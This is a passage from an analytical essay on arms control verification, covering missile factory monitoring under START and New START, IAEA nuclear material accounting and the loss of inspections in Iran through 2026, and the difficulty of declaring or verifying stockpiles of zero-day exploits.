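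But the total can be no more accurate than the baseline. Votkinsk had also assembled the SS-23, the missile found undeclared in three Warsaw Pact countries in 1990. If Moscow was right that it had handed those missiles over before the INF Treaty took effect, they had left the factory before the first American monitors arrived. An undeclared factory would cause the same kind of error. START I therefore also allowed inspections of suspect sites, including Pavlograd after the monitors had left.

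### New START replaces monitors with a message

The American monitors left Votkinsk when START I expired in December 2009, and New START did not bring them back. It relied instead on each missile's unique identifier and on 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so analysts could know when to look at the plant. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that such notifications help each side follow missile movements by satellite.

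The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) mentions several reasons for the change: the wish for a cheaper and simpler system, better relations with Russia, and the different limits in the new treaty. The Bush administration had already left monitoring at Votkinsk out of a proposal it gave Russia in November 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011).

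Critics objected to giving up a permanent post at the plant that built Russia's newest missiles. The 48-hour rule depends on honest reporting, so it gives no direct warning if the factory ships a missile secretly. Satellites might miss the departure if analysts didn't know when to look, whereas a resident monitor would see every large vehicle that left. Identifiers help only if inspectors later find the unreported missile, and a state hiding one would presumably keep it away from sites open to inspection.

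The defenders replied that this kind of cheating no longer mattered much. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START I, said the monitoring dated from a time when Washington worried that Moscow could bring together large numbers of spare missiles and spare launchers, and that this had "proven not to be a genuine worry". New START limited launchers but set no ceiling on stored missiles. Defense Secretary Robert Gates judged that Russia could not gain a militarily significant advantage by cheating, partly because American forces could survive an attack and adapt.

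The defenders were probably right about New START's own limits, since secretly building a few dozen missiles would have been slow and expensive and gained very little. Their argument is much weaker for a treaty that bans a weapon entirely or limits the total stock. Resident monitors would not have kept verification going in 2023. Russia was already refusing to admit American inspectors when it stopped sending notifications, and it would almost certainly have sent the monitors home.

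### What the gate needed

Monitors at the gate cut the interval between declarations to almost nothing. Suppose a plant could assemble four banned missiles a month, and that 50 would be militarily significant. Building 50 would take just over a year, but monitors who checked every canister would find the first missile as it left the plant. That would leave enough time to respond, even if the response took ten months.

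Counting missiles at the gate depended on the physical features of missiles and their factories. Large missiles came from very few assembly plants, and each left as a single heavy object that needed a railcar or a big truck. A fence could force all such vehicles through one exit, and no civilian product had the same shape, so inspectors could clear nearly all the traffic with a tape measure. The only lookalike was another missile, and the two sides needed a $40 million machine and a month of argument to measure the 20-centimetre difference. Advanced chip factories may offer a comparable bottleneck, but a few people can carry chips out by hand, and a software exploit can be sent over a network.

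The monitors also could not judge a missile's quality. When Votkinsk moved from the SS-25 to the SS-27, they could identify the new type, measure its canister and write down its number, but they could not tell at the gate how much better it was as a weapon.

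## Nuclear safeguards: measuring material as it moves

Inspectors could count each missile that left Votkinsk. But uranium and plutonium often pass through a plant as a gas, a liquid or a powder, so inspectors have to measure them, and no measurement is exact. The IAEA has worked on this problem in civilian nuclear plants for decades, because a government could secretly divert some of the material to weapons. It combines periodic stocktaking with seals, cameras and automatic detectors. In Iran, it lost most of the automatic monitoring in 2021 and 2022, and nearly all access after the bombing of June 2025.

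### How often inspectors need to look

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share, and the IAEA calls uranium highly enriched if the share is 20% or more. It treats highly enriched uranium and plutonium as "direct-use" materials because a state could make a bomb from them without enriching them further or putting them in a reactor.

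For each class of material, the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives a significant quantity, roughly the amount a state might need for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also gives a conversion time, the time the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The 2001 edition adds timeliness goals, the times within which inspectors aim to detect a sudden diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
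|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

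The IAEA bases its inspection timetable on how close each material is to being usable in a weapon, so inspectors visit a store of separated plutonium far more often than a store of natural uranium, even if the uranium store is much larger. New START, by contrast, applied one timetable to every missile.

Even under the one-month goal, a state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have bomb components ready almost three weeks before the next one. The conversion times, however, assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude transport and final assembly. The IAEA accepts longer intervals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, and it now designs a separate inspection plan for each state.

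A few kilograms of nuclear material is tiny compared with the amounts in the American and Russian arsenals, but a first bomb would transform the position of a country that had none, so the IAEA tries to detect losses that small.

### When the error is as big as a bomb

At least once a year, the operator of a plant normally stops to measure everything on site and closes the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

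Nuclear material accounting works like bookkeeping for any other stock, except that the balance is almost never zero. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and finds 54 kg at the end. The balance is 50 + 800 − 790 − 54, so 6 kg is unaccounted for.

If a reprocessing plant's records show 6 kg of plutonium missing, someone may have stolen it, but measurement error is a likelier explanation. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% when such a plant calculates its material balance. On 800 kg of plutonium, that gives a standard deviation of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Even if no plutonium had been taken, the plant would show a shortfall or surplus of at least 6 kg about 45% of the time.

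Inspectors also have to avoid accusing honest operators. The IAEA usually sets its tests so that no more than 5% of balances raise an alarm when no material has been diverted, which at this plant means ignoring any apparent loss below about 13 kg. If the operator diverted 8 kg, the balance would have only a 26% chance of raising the alarm. The diversion would have to reach 23 kg for that chance to rise to 90%, the IAEA's "high" detection probability. The problem grows with the size of the plant.

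| Plutonium handled in a year | Expected error (one standard deviation) | Smallest diversion with a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | 0.8 kg | 2.3 kg |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 23 kg |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 234 kg |

The bottom row represents a plant about the size of Japan's Rokkasho plant at full design capacity. The 1% figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. But even if the error were half as large, the smallest diversion in that row would still amount to more than 14 significant quantities.

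Operators can close the balance more often. In near-real-time accountancy, they keep a running record of every item and give the IAEA prompt access to it. More frequent balances make a large, sudden loss easier to detect, because less material has passed through since the last one. They help less against someone who takes a little each week, especially if the instruments are always slightly wrong in the same direction, because the small losses then look like part of the usual error.

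Enrichment plants are easier to audit. Their expected measurement error is only 0.2%, so a plant making highly enriched uranium would have to handle 12.5 tonnes of uranium-235 in a year before the standard deviation reached 25 kg. Iran never came close to handling that much, so measurement error was not the main obstacle to verification there.

### Seals, cameras and a detector on the pipe

Inspectors who relied on accounts alone would be easy to deceive. The IAEA's list of known tricks includes borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are present and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Inspectors guard against these by monitoring the material between visits. If they measure the contents of a container, seal it and find the seal intact three months later, they can rely on the old measurement. They call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. Inspectors also use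 cameras to monitor rooms and machines, and unattended detectors to measure material as it passes through a plant.

Iran accepted an unusually large amount of this equipment under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg. At Natanz, the main enrichment plant, the IAEA attached an online enrichment monitor to the pipes that carried uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. One sensor detected gamma rays from the uranium-235, while others measured pressure and temperature to find the total amount of gas. Together, these readings gave the enrichment level. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022), inspectors could follow the work remotely. They could also ask for access to the plant every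 day.

The deal also covered the production of centrifuges. A plant's enrichment capacity depends on how many centrifuges it has and how good they are, so the IAEA monitored the workshops that made rotor tubes, the fast-spinning cylinders inside centrifuges, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of some rotors. If inspectors know how many rotors a country has made, they know the maximum number of centrifuges it could be running, including any in a secret plant. They can know this long before such a plant enriches anything.

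In January 2022, the IAEA sealed all the production machines at a workshop in Karaj, and production of rotor tubes and bellows there stopped. Sealing a machine is a simple way to verify that it produces nothing. When Iran wanted to use the machines at Natanz that April, the IAEA installed cameras before removing the seals. As with missile factories, a count would omit anything made in an undeclared workshop. Inspectors also need to know the centrifuge model to estimate capacity from the number of rotors, because Iran's newer centrifuges enrich uranium several times faster than its first ones.

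The monitoring was cheap for what it covered. The IAEA estimated that verifying the deal cost €9.8 million a year in 2022 prices, including the wider access to sites that Iran had accepted under an agreement called the Additional Protocol.

### Iran keeps the recordings

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began abandoning its commitments in steps in May 2019. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the deal's monitoring rules and the Additional Protocol. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's equipment kept recording, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. Inspectors could service the cameras every three months but could not see the footage. If Iran returned to the deal, the IAEA would get the recordings and could fill in the missing period, but until then the cameras gave it no warning.

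Even the stored record had gaps. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), an incident at Karaj in June 2021 damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Iran did not let the inspectors replace the cameras until December, and the inspectors could not be certain whether the workshop had made anything in the meantime.

In June 2022, Iran had the IAEA remove all the equipment it had installed under the deal, including 27 cameras and the enrichment monitor. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the existing record might still be usable if the equipment went back within three to four weeks. Iran did not put it back. By September, more than 12 weeks had passed, and the IAEA set out in a new report what it would take to recover:

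- Iran would have to hand over all its records for the missing period.
- The IAEA would need extra inspection measures to check those records.
- It would also have to find out whether the recordings made before June 2022 were complete and accurate.

Even if all of this went well, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in matching Iran's declared centrifuges to the situation before February 2021. It did not know how many rotors Iran had made since then, so it could not just add new production to the old baseline. Inspectors could count every centrifuge Iran showed them but could not tell whether there were others. In May 2025, the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it.

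The IAEA still knew a good deal about Iran's uranium. Iran's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remained in force, so inspectors regularly visited the enrichment plants and measured the product once operators had removed it from the process. Between mid-May and late August 2022, for example, Iran estimated that its pilot plant at Natanz had made 18.5 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60%. This contained about 7.5 kg of uranium-235, so the plant would have needed about 11 months to make a significant quantity at the same rate.

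For four years, the IAEA knew Iran's stock of uranium but not its capacity to enrich more. This was tolerable while all the known enrichment took place in plants that inspectors could visit. The missing centrifuge count mainly raised concern about secret plants, and the IAEA had lost other protections against those too. Without the Additional Protocol, it could not make short-notice visits elsewhere. Iran had also stopped following a rule that required it to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. The older version normally required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

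### After the strikes

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors.

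The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the last estimate of Iran's uranium stock as 9,874.9 kg on the day the bombing began, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that 440.9 kg, which would contain up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to check unirradiated direct-use material of this kind every month, but by December 2026 it had not seen this material for almost 18 months.

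Inspectors regained only partial access. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reports that by November inspectors had visited some of the 13 undamaged nuclear facilities but none of the seven damaged ones that had held nuclear material. On 20 November, the board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement no longer valid.

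The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and verification stopped altogether. The war ended in June with a preliminary deal. Grossi said Iran's promise not to build a weapon would require "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). But the deal left the nuclear programme for later talks, and inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr power station.

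Without access to the other sites, the IAEA has been relying on commercial satellite images. These show regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran is believed to keep much of its most enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles are carrying. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The old gap in the centrifuge record has become much more serious because Iran's known plants are out of action, so its ability to enrich uranium now depends largely on machines the IAEA has not been able to count since 2021.

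Iran's reasons for refusing access are partly about secrecy. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not proceed while President Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. Iran also wanted assurance that information from inspections would stay confidential, and complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. These arguments may be convenient for Iran, which has an obvious interest in keeping its nuclear options open. Still, an inspection that found the uranium would also reveal its location to a potential attacker. This is an extreme case of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

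Governments have not agreed on how to respond to the loss of monitoring. In September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action there (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran says it will accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. On 12 November, Trump said that the United States did not need a deal (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). A week later, four Western governments pressed Iran to let the inspectors back in, complaining that continuity of knowledge about the highly enriched uranium had been missing for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

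If inspectors return, they will probably find the uranium easier to account for than the centrifuges, because they have a recent and reliable figure to compare it with. Even a small shortfall would matter, though. Suppose Iran presents 400 kg of the 440.9 kg and says the rest is under rubble. The missing 40.9 kg would contain up to 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to dig it out or decide whether to believe Iran's explanation. Furlong reports in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* that former officials regard the scale and degree of access as crucial.

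### Ban new production, or count the old stock too?

In Iran, inspectors tried to track both the stock of uranium and the means of producing more. Governments have argued for decades over whether a worldwide treaty should also track both. The proposed fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. It would matter most for the countries that already have nuclear weapons, since nearly all others have given up such production under the NPT.

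In 1995, the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that works by consensus, agreed on a mandate to negotiate a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. The mandate left open whether the treaty should cover material that states had already made. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and India have favoured a ban on new production only. Pakistan wants existing stocks included, and from 2009 it blocked the start of negotiations. Many states without nuclear weapons, including Egypt and South Africa, have also wanted stocks covered, because they see the treaty as a step towards disarmament.

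Pakistan objects to a ban on new production because it would lock in existing differences between stockpiles. In a hypothetical case where one country has 5,000 kg of plutonium and its rival has 500 kg, the ban would fix the ratio at ten to one. The smaller power would give up its chance to catch up, while the larger one would keep enough for more than 600 bombs. Pakistan considers itself the weaker power because India has a larger stock of material that could go into weapons. The ban would affect the oldest nuclear powers much less, because by 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all announced an end to production for weapons and still had plenty of material.

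A strong practical argument for a production-only treaty is that inspectors could check enrichment and reprocessing plants with the methods they already use in civilian ones, without entering weapons stores or seeing warhead parts. Some cases would still be hard to settle, such as when the owner of undeclared plutonium claims to have made it before the ban. Chemical analysis can often show when someone last purified the plutonium, but if it has been purified more than once, that date doesn't show when it was made.

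Verifying old stocks would be much harder, because even their owners do not know exactly how much they made. In 1996, the US Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium production in which 2.8 tonnes remained unaccounted for. Early estimates and measurement errors probably explain most of it, but the gap equals 350 significant quantities. A treaty could require states to declare their stocks, or to place surplus material under inspection, but nobody could prove that they had declared everything. In 2010, Brazil suggested a compromise in which a framework treaty would have one protocol to ban new production and another to deal with existing material.

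How much a production ban achieves on its own depends mostly on how long the existing stock lasts. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so more than 99.8% of a country's stock would remain 50 years after a ban. Tritium, a form of hydrogen that many warheads use to increase their explosive power, has a half-life of about 12 years, so about 94% of it would be gone by then. A ban therefore does little to reduce existing stocks of long-lived material, and AI chips made before an agreement would pose a similar problem for at least a few years. If a stock decays or becomes obsolete quickly, a verified halt in production would eventually remove most of it without anyone having to find it.

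## Declaring a stockpile of zero-day exploits

Exploits are much harder to inspect without making them less useful to their owner than uranium, which an inspector can weigh, or a missile, which an inspector can measure. This is especially true of exploits that use a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched. Governments keep such exploits for spying and sabotage, and an exploit loses much of its value once a patch exists. Under a treaty like New START, each government would have to describe its exploits to a likely target.

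Two rival states could each promise to hold no more than 100 zero-day exploits and copy New START's system of half-yearly lists, notifications within five days and short-notice inspections.

### New START's rules applied to code

| Rule in New START | Equivalent for exploits | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gives a full list of its missiles | Each side lists every exploit it holds | A precise entry tells the reader where the flaw is |
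| Every missile has a permanent identifier | Every file has a digital fingerprint | Changing one character produces a new fingerprint |
| The list shows where each missile is based | The list names a server | Copies can be anywhere, and moving one takes seconds |
| The owner gives 48 hours' notice before a new missile leaves the factory | The owner reports each new exploit | There is no factory to watch for unreported ones |
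| Inspectors pick a missile and count its warheads | Inspectors pick an exploit and read its code | They learn how to block it |
| The owner leaves a destroyed missile in the open for satellites to see | The owner reports the flaw to the software's maker | Very little, if the maker issues a patch |

The last rule works surprisingly well. A public patch works against every copy of an exploit at once, whereas deleting a file proves nothing because the owner may have kept a copy. Two states could therefore verify that they had given up particular exploits, but listing the ones they keep is a problem.

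How much a list reveals depends on what each entry contains. A bare total, such as "80 exploits", reveals almost nothing about any of them, but nobody could check it. It is also unclear what to count. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, examined a real inventory in which some exploits needed several flaws chained together, and a single flaw could lead to separate exploits for different products. About 14% of the entries were only rough demonstrations that a flaw was usable.

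A fuller entry might name the product, the type of flaw and the kind of access the exploit gives. The private research group that supplied RAND's data recorded all three, along with the date it found each flaw and the analyst who wrote the exploit. The other side's engineers would learn from such an entry which product to search, but not exactly where the flaw is. They still could not tell a real entry from an invented one.

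An entry has to be more precise to identify a single flaw. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining the class of weakness, the software platform and the name of the function that contains the flaw. A function is a small named section of a program, so anyone who reads a true entry has only a short piece of code to search. The other side could then protect its own computers, ask the software's maker for a patch, or build its own exploit. In RAND's sample, the median time from finding a usable flaw to finishing the exploit was 22 days.

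A declared exploit would still work against some targets. Many organisations are slow to install patches, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that known flaws remain central to attacks on businesses. In RAND's sample, 13 of the 207 exploits used flaws in products that their makers had stopped maintaining, so those flaws would never be patched. But states want zero-days mainly for targets that keep their software up to date, and a declared exploit would soon stop working against those.

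### Inspecting, copying and counting

If the entries were vague, verification would depend more on inspections, and Roguski (2021), in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, explains why inspections would fail too. He divides a cyber weapon into a means of reaching the target, an exploit that gets past its defences, and a payload that does the spying or damage. Inspectors would have to read the weapon's code. Their government could then patch its own systems and update its malware detectors, which might catch the payload even where the flaw remained.

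If inspecting an exploit ruined it, inspections at New START's rate of ten warhead inspections a year would use up a tenth of a stockpile of 100 exploits in a year. The inspected state would also have a strong reason to list its least valuable exploits and leave out the best.

Roguski also objects that code can be copied to any computer, so inspectors looking for undeclared exploits would need access to the government's entire network, which no state would accept.

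Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, add that such access would show inspectors where the network was vulnerable. A team sent to check a limit on exploits could learn enough to make new ones. They also see no good equivalent of satellite monitoring. A satellite takes pictures from a distance, but to check a rival's cyber arsenal remotely, a state would have to break into its networks. The rival might not be able to tell the break-in from preparation for an attack.

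They also doubt that a count would mean much. Some cyber weapons work only against one particular target, so a state with 100 exploits is not necessarily stronger than one with 50. And they ask how anyone could count virtual weapons that nobody can destroy and that the owner could keep regenerating. They are right that nobody can prove a file is gone, although a patch can make it useless. Regeneration is a more lasting problem, because programmers keep writing new flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats the undiscovered flaws in a system as a pool:

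change in the pool = new flaws − flaws discovered − flaws removed by other changes

If software never changed, searchers would eventually find all its vulnerabilities. But new code keeps adding more, so a state that gave up 20 exploits under a treaty could probably find 20 others. A ceiling on numbers could still work, but a one-off reduction would not last without continued checks.

In Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control (Apropos of the New York Times Editorial)*, Herb Lin questions whether a numerical ceiling makes sense. He argues that states collect as many zero-days as they can, however many the other side has, so a promise of equal numbers would offer them little. Spying and sabotage also rely on the same ways into a computer, which means a limit on destructive weapons would restrict espionage too. These objections would remain even if verification were perfect.

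### How long exploits last

Critics of periodic lists often assume that exploits go out of date too quickly to be declared this way. Max Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons can do harm only temporarily, which makes them different from other weapons in kind as well as degree. How long a cyberweapon stays effective depends on the flaw it exploits, the access it needs, its payload, the attacker and the defender. Smeets thinks the temporary nature of these weapons favours great powers and means weapons programmes should be funded differently. It may also help explain why states have used cyberweapons much less than espionage tools.

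Replacement can be expensive. In a RAND study for the US Marine Corps, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimate that keeping at least five working weapons would cost $125–375 million over five years, or $5–15 million per weapon per year.

Although a zero-day exploit is temporary, it may last for years. Ablon and Bogart studied an inventory of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Some members of the group that built them had worked for governments, and governments used many of the group's products, so the collection is a reasonable stand-in for a state's stockpile. Three analysts searched public databases, mailing lists and other sources to see whether anyone else had revealed the flaw behind each exploit.

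For the lifetime estimate, Ablon and Bogart used 127 exploits with a known discovery date. Each flaw was either still secret or had become public through someone outside the group. Since many were still secret when the study ended, they had to extrapolate, and they chose a model with a constant rate of loss, which is also the assumption behind the turnover formula. Their main results were:

- The mean life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years.
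- Half the flaws had become public after about five years.
- A quarter had become public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

They also estimated that if a stockpile's owner threw out the dead exploits once a year, outsiders would rediscover a median of 5.76% of the stockpile each year. A constant loss at that rate would imply a mean life of about 17 years, but the estimated mean is 6.9 years, which implies a loss of about 13% a year. The two calculations used different sets of exploits, and the 5.76% is a median of yearly figures that varied widely. The lifetime estimate is probably the safer guide to turnover.

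Even 6.9 years may overstate how long exploits last. The estimate leaves out 21 exploits that stopped working on current software because programmers had rewritten the code without noticing the flaw. Several researchers told RAND that such changes ended more of their exploits than rediscovery did. RAND also left out seven exploits the group had bought from outsiders, which lasted less than a year and a half on average. But the group withheld 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations, and these may well have stayed secret for a long time.

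Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found much more rediscovery in a different kind of data: more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, that people had reported to software makers. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%. Rates for individual products ranged from about 3% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to 21.9% for Android phones, with the Chrome browser at 10.8%. These are the revised figures. The first version of the paper gave slightly higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it included repeat reports from Google's own automatic testing.

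The data only cover the time between the first report and the public fix, so a longer wait might have produced more duplicates. But people who report flaws, often for a reward, may search the same popular products with similar tools, while a state can look elsewhere. There is very little evidence from government stockpiles. Herr and colleagues mention a leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency, in which someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws. They warn against reading much into this, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

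Other studies give shorter lives, but they measure between different events. Tierney and colleagues measured from the last major software release before a flaw's discovery to the release of the patch, using data up to August 2022. Flaws in software that runs business networks lasted longest, averaging 1,115 days. An older study cited in *SoK* (2026) found that attacks using zero-days went on for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. The table shows what each figure would mean for a half-yearly list if losses were constant.

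| Mean life | Where the figure comes from | Exploits gone after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | Privately held exploits, 2002–2016 | 7% |
| 1,115 days | Business network software, data to 2022 | 15% |
| 312 days | Zero-days that attackers were already using | 44% |
| 6 months | Hypothetical | 63% |

*Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reports a much shorter "zero-day window", with a mean of 34.2 days and a median of 9 days across 937 records. In one of its databases, 71% of the flaws received a patch on the same day. These figures seem to reflect how quickly vendors fix a flaw once it comes to light, so they are weak evidence of how long a state could keep one secret.

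All the lifetime figures in the table come from before AI became good at finding flaws. *SoK* points out that the older studies described discovery by people and by fuzzers (programs that feed random data into software until it crashes). Willy Tarreau, who deals with security reports for the Linux kernel, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week but was receiving five to ten a day by early 2026. Most were correct, and every day different people were reporting the same bug, which Tarreau said had "never happened before". According to the kernel's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, flaws found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) quotes Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat, who had also seen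 independent groups report the same flaw before its details were public.

These reports strongly suggest that rediscovery has sped up, but they do not give a rate. Flaws that many people find with the same tools are probably the easier ones to find, and a state could run those tools itself and rely on exploits for the flaws the tools miss. There seems to be no newer public measurement of how long privately held exploits last. The six-month figure is therefore only an illustration, though it no longer looks far-fetched.

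### Speed is the smaller problem

By RAND's figures, New START's six-month timetable would have been fast enough. A list of 100 exploits would have lost about seven in six months, and a new list every eight months would still have kept turnover below 10%. If exploits lasted six months on average, the parties would need a new list about every 19 days to stay below that limit. That would be inconvenient, but a computer could produce the list automatically.

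New exploits are a bigger timing problem than old ones going out of date. Half the exploits in RAND's sample took 22 days or less to build once their developers had found the flaw, although finding it usually took longer. A state could also buy finished exploits. A state might therefore go well over a ceiling of 100 and back under it between two half-yearly lists. A five-day reporting rule would shorten the gap, but only for a state that reported honestly.

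The need for secrecy would make declarations a problem even if exploits lasted for ever. A state that gave a precise list of 100 exploits could lose most of their value within weeks, and more frequent lists would only expose the replacements sooner. Inspections would do similar damage. Inspecting ten exploits a year from a stock of 100 would ruin almost as many as the 13 or so that the owner would lose anyway, based on RAND's estimate of an exploit's average life.

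### Comparing lists without showing them

Two states could still find out which exploits they both hold without revealing the rest. Reinhold and colleagues designed a system called ExTRUST to do this. They assume a state has less reason to keep an exploit if a rival has it too, because the exploit may no longer work against that rival and the rival could use it against the state's own computers. If both states learn that they hold the same exploit, they may decide to have the underlying flaw patched.

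A simple way to compare lists would be to exchange hashes, which are fixed-length codes calculated from data. The same entry always gives the same hash, and nobody can practically run the calculation backwards. Reinhold and colleagues built a prototype that stored hashes in a shared ledger, but found it unsafe because the entries are too easy to guess. Weakness classes and platforms come from public lists, and function names usually consist of a few English words. A state could hash a huge number of guesses on its own computers until one matched, without the other side ever knowing. Adding a secret random number to each entry would stop the guessing, but two states with the same flaw would then get different hashes and miss the match.

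Their final design uses secure multi-party computation, a method by which several parties calculate a result together while keeping their inputs hidden from one another. If state A holds 90 exploits and state B holds 60, with six in common, it works like this:

1. Each state describes every exploit by weakness class, platform and function, and turns the description into a hash.
2. They agree on a list length, say 100. A adds 10 random dummy entries and B adds 40, so neither reveals how many exploits it has.
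3. Each state attaches two secret keys to every entry, one meaning "match" and the other "no match".
4. Their computers jointly compare the lists in encrypted form. For each entry, the calculation releases one of the two keys. Everyone can see the keys, but only the state that chose them knows what they mean.
5. A and B each learn which six of their own exploits the other also holds. They learn nothing about the other 84 and 54.

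With more than two states, the system also hides which other state has the matching exploit. The design protects an honest state even if all the others try to cheat in the calculation. It prevents the guessing attack on the prototype because nobody has a list of hashes to test guesses against on their own.

The calculation is fast enough for regular use. Reinhold and colleagues estimated the running time with a random calculation of the same size, on five servers with a simulated long-distance connection:

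| States | Entries per state | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 500 | 31 minutes |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.5 hours |

The time the comparison takes rises roughly with the square of the number of states, but arms control talks rarely involve more than a few. States could run the comparison every day or every week, so even rapid turnover in their stockpiles would not be much of an obstacle. These are only estimates, and no government has tried the system with a real stockpile.

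Two experts may describe the same flaw differently, for instance by choosing a broader or narrower weakness class, and the system would then miss the match. Reinhold and colleagues accept missed matches because a false match would be worse. It could lead a state to give up an exploit that nobody else had. They leave open how often experts working separately would produce the same description.

A state could also fill its spare places with guesses instead of dummies. If it guessed the right function in a rival's favourite target, it would learn from the match that the function had a flaw. It could make far fewer guesses this way than against the prototype, but the system doesn't check that each entry corresponds to a working exploit.

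The number of exploits the system could remove depends on how much stockpiles overlap, which is unknown. Ablon and Bogart could compare their private collection only with publicly known flaws, not with any government's secret stockpile. Some overlap is likely because, as CFR's *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* explains, sellers offer cheaper, non-exclusive exploits to several clients. If AI tools are leading different governments to the same flaws, the overlap may be growing, which would make a system like ExTRUST more useful.

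But it could not enforce the ceiling of 100, because it compares only the exploits that states choose to enter. State A could submit the 30 exploits it would least mind losing, add 70 dummies and leave its best 60 off the list. Its rival could not detect the omission from the dummies, because honest states also use them to hide their totals. A state could even submit only dummies, and its rival would see the same result as if both had entered complete lists with no exploits in common.

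## Measuring how fast a state produces cyber capabilities

A rival that cannot safely inspect a stock of exploits might still try to measure how fast the stock is growing. In any year, the number of new zero-days that a state keeps is roughly:

new zero-days kept = found by its own staff + bought + received from others − passed to software makers

Each term leaves some trace. Legislatures approve budgets, brokers know what they have sold, software makers receive reports of flaws, and security companies detect some exploits in use. None of these sources gives as clear a view of production as inspectors had at the gate of a missile factory, but states could exchange totals without identifying any individual flaw.

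### Staff, budgets and purchases

The number of people looking for flaws is the nearest equivalent of a factory's production capacity. Outsiders can learn something about it from published budgets, job advertisements and leaks. But as Benincasa (2026) points out in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, finding flaws depends mainly on skill rather than physical infrastructure, so the work is hard to locate or restrict.

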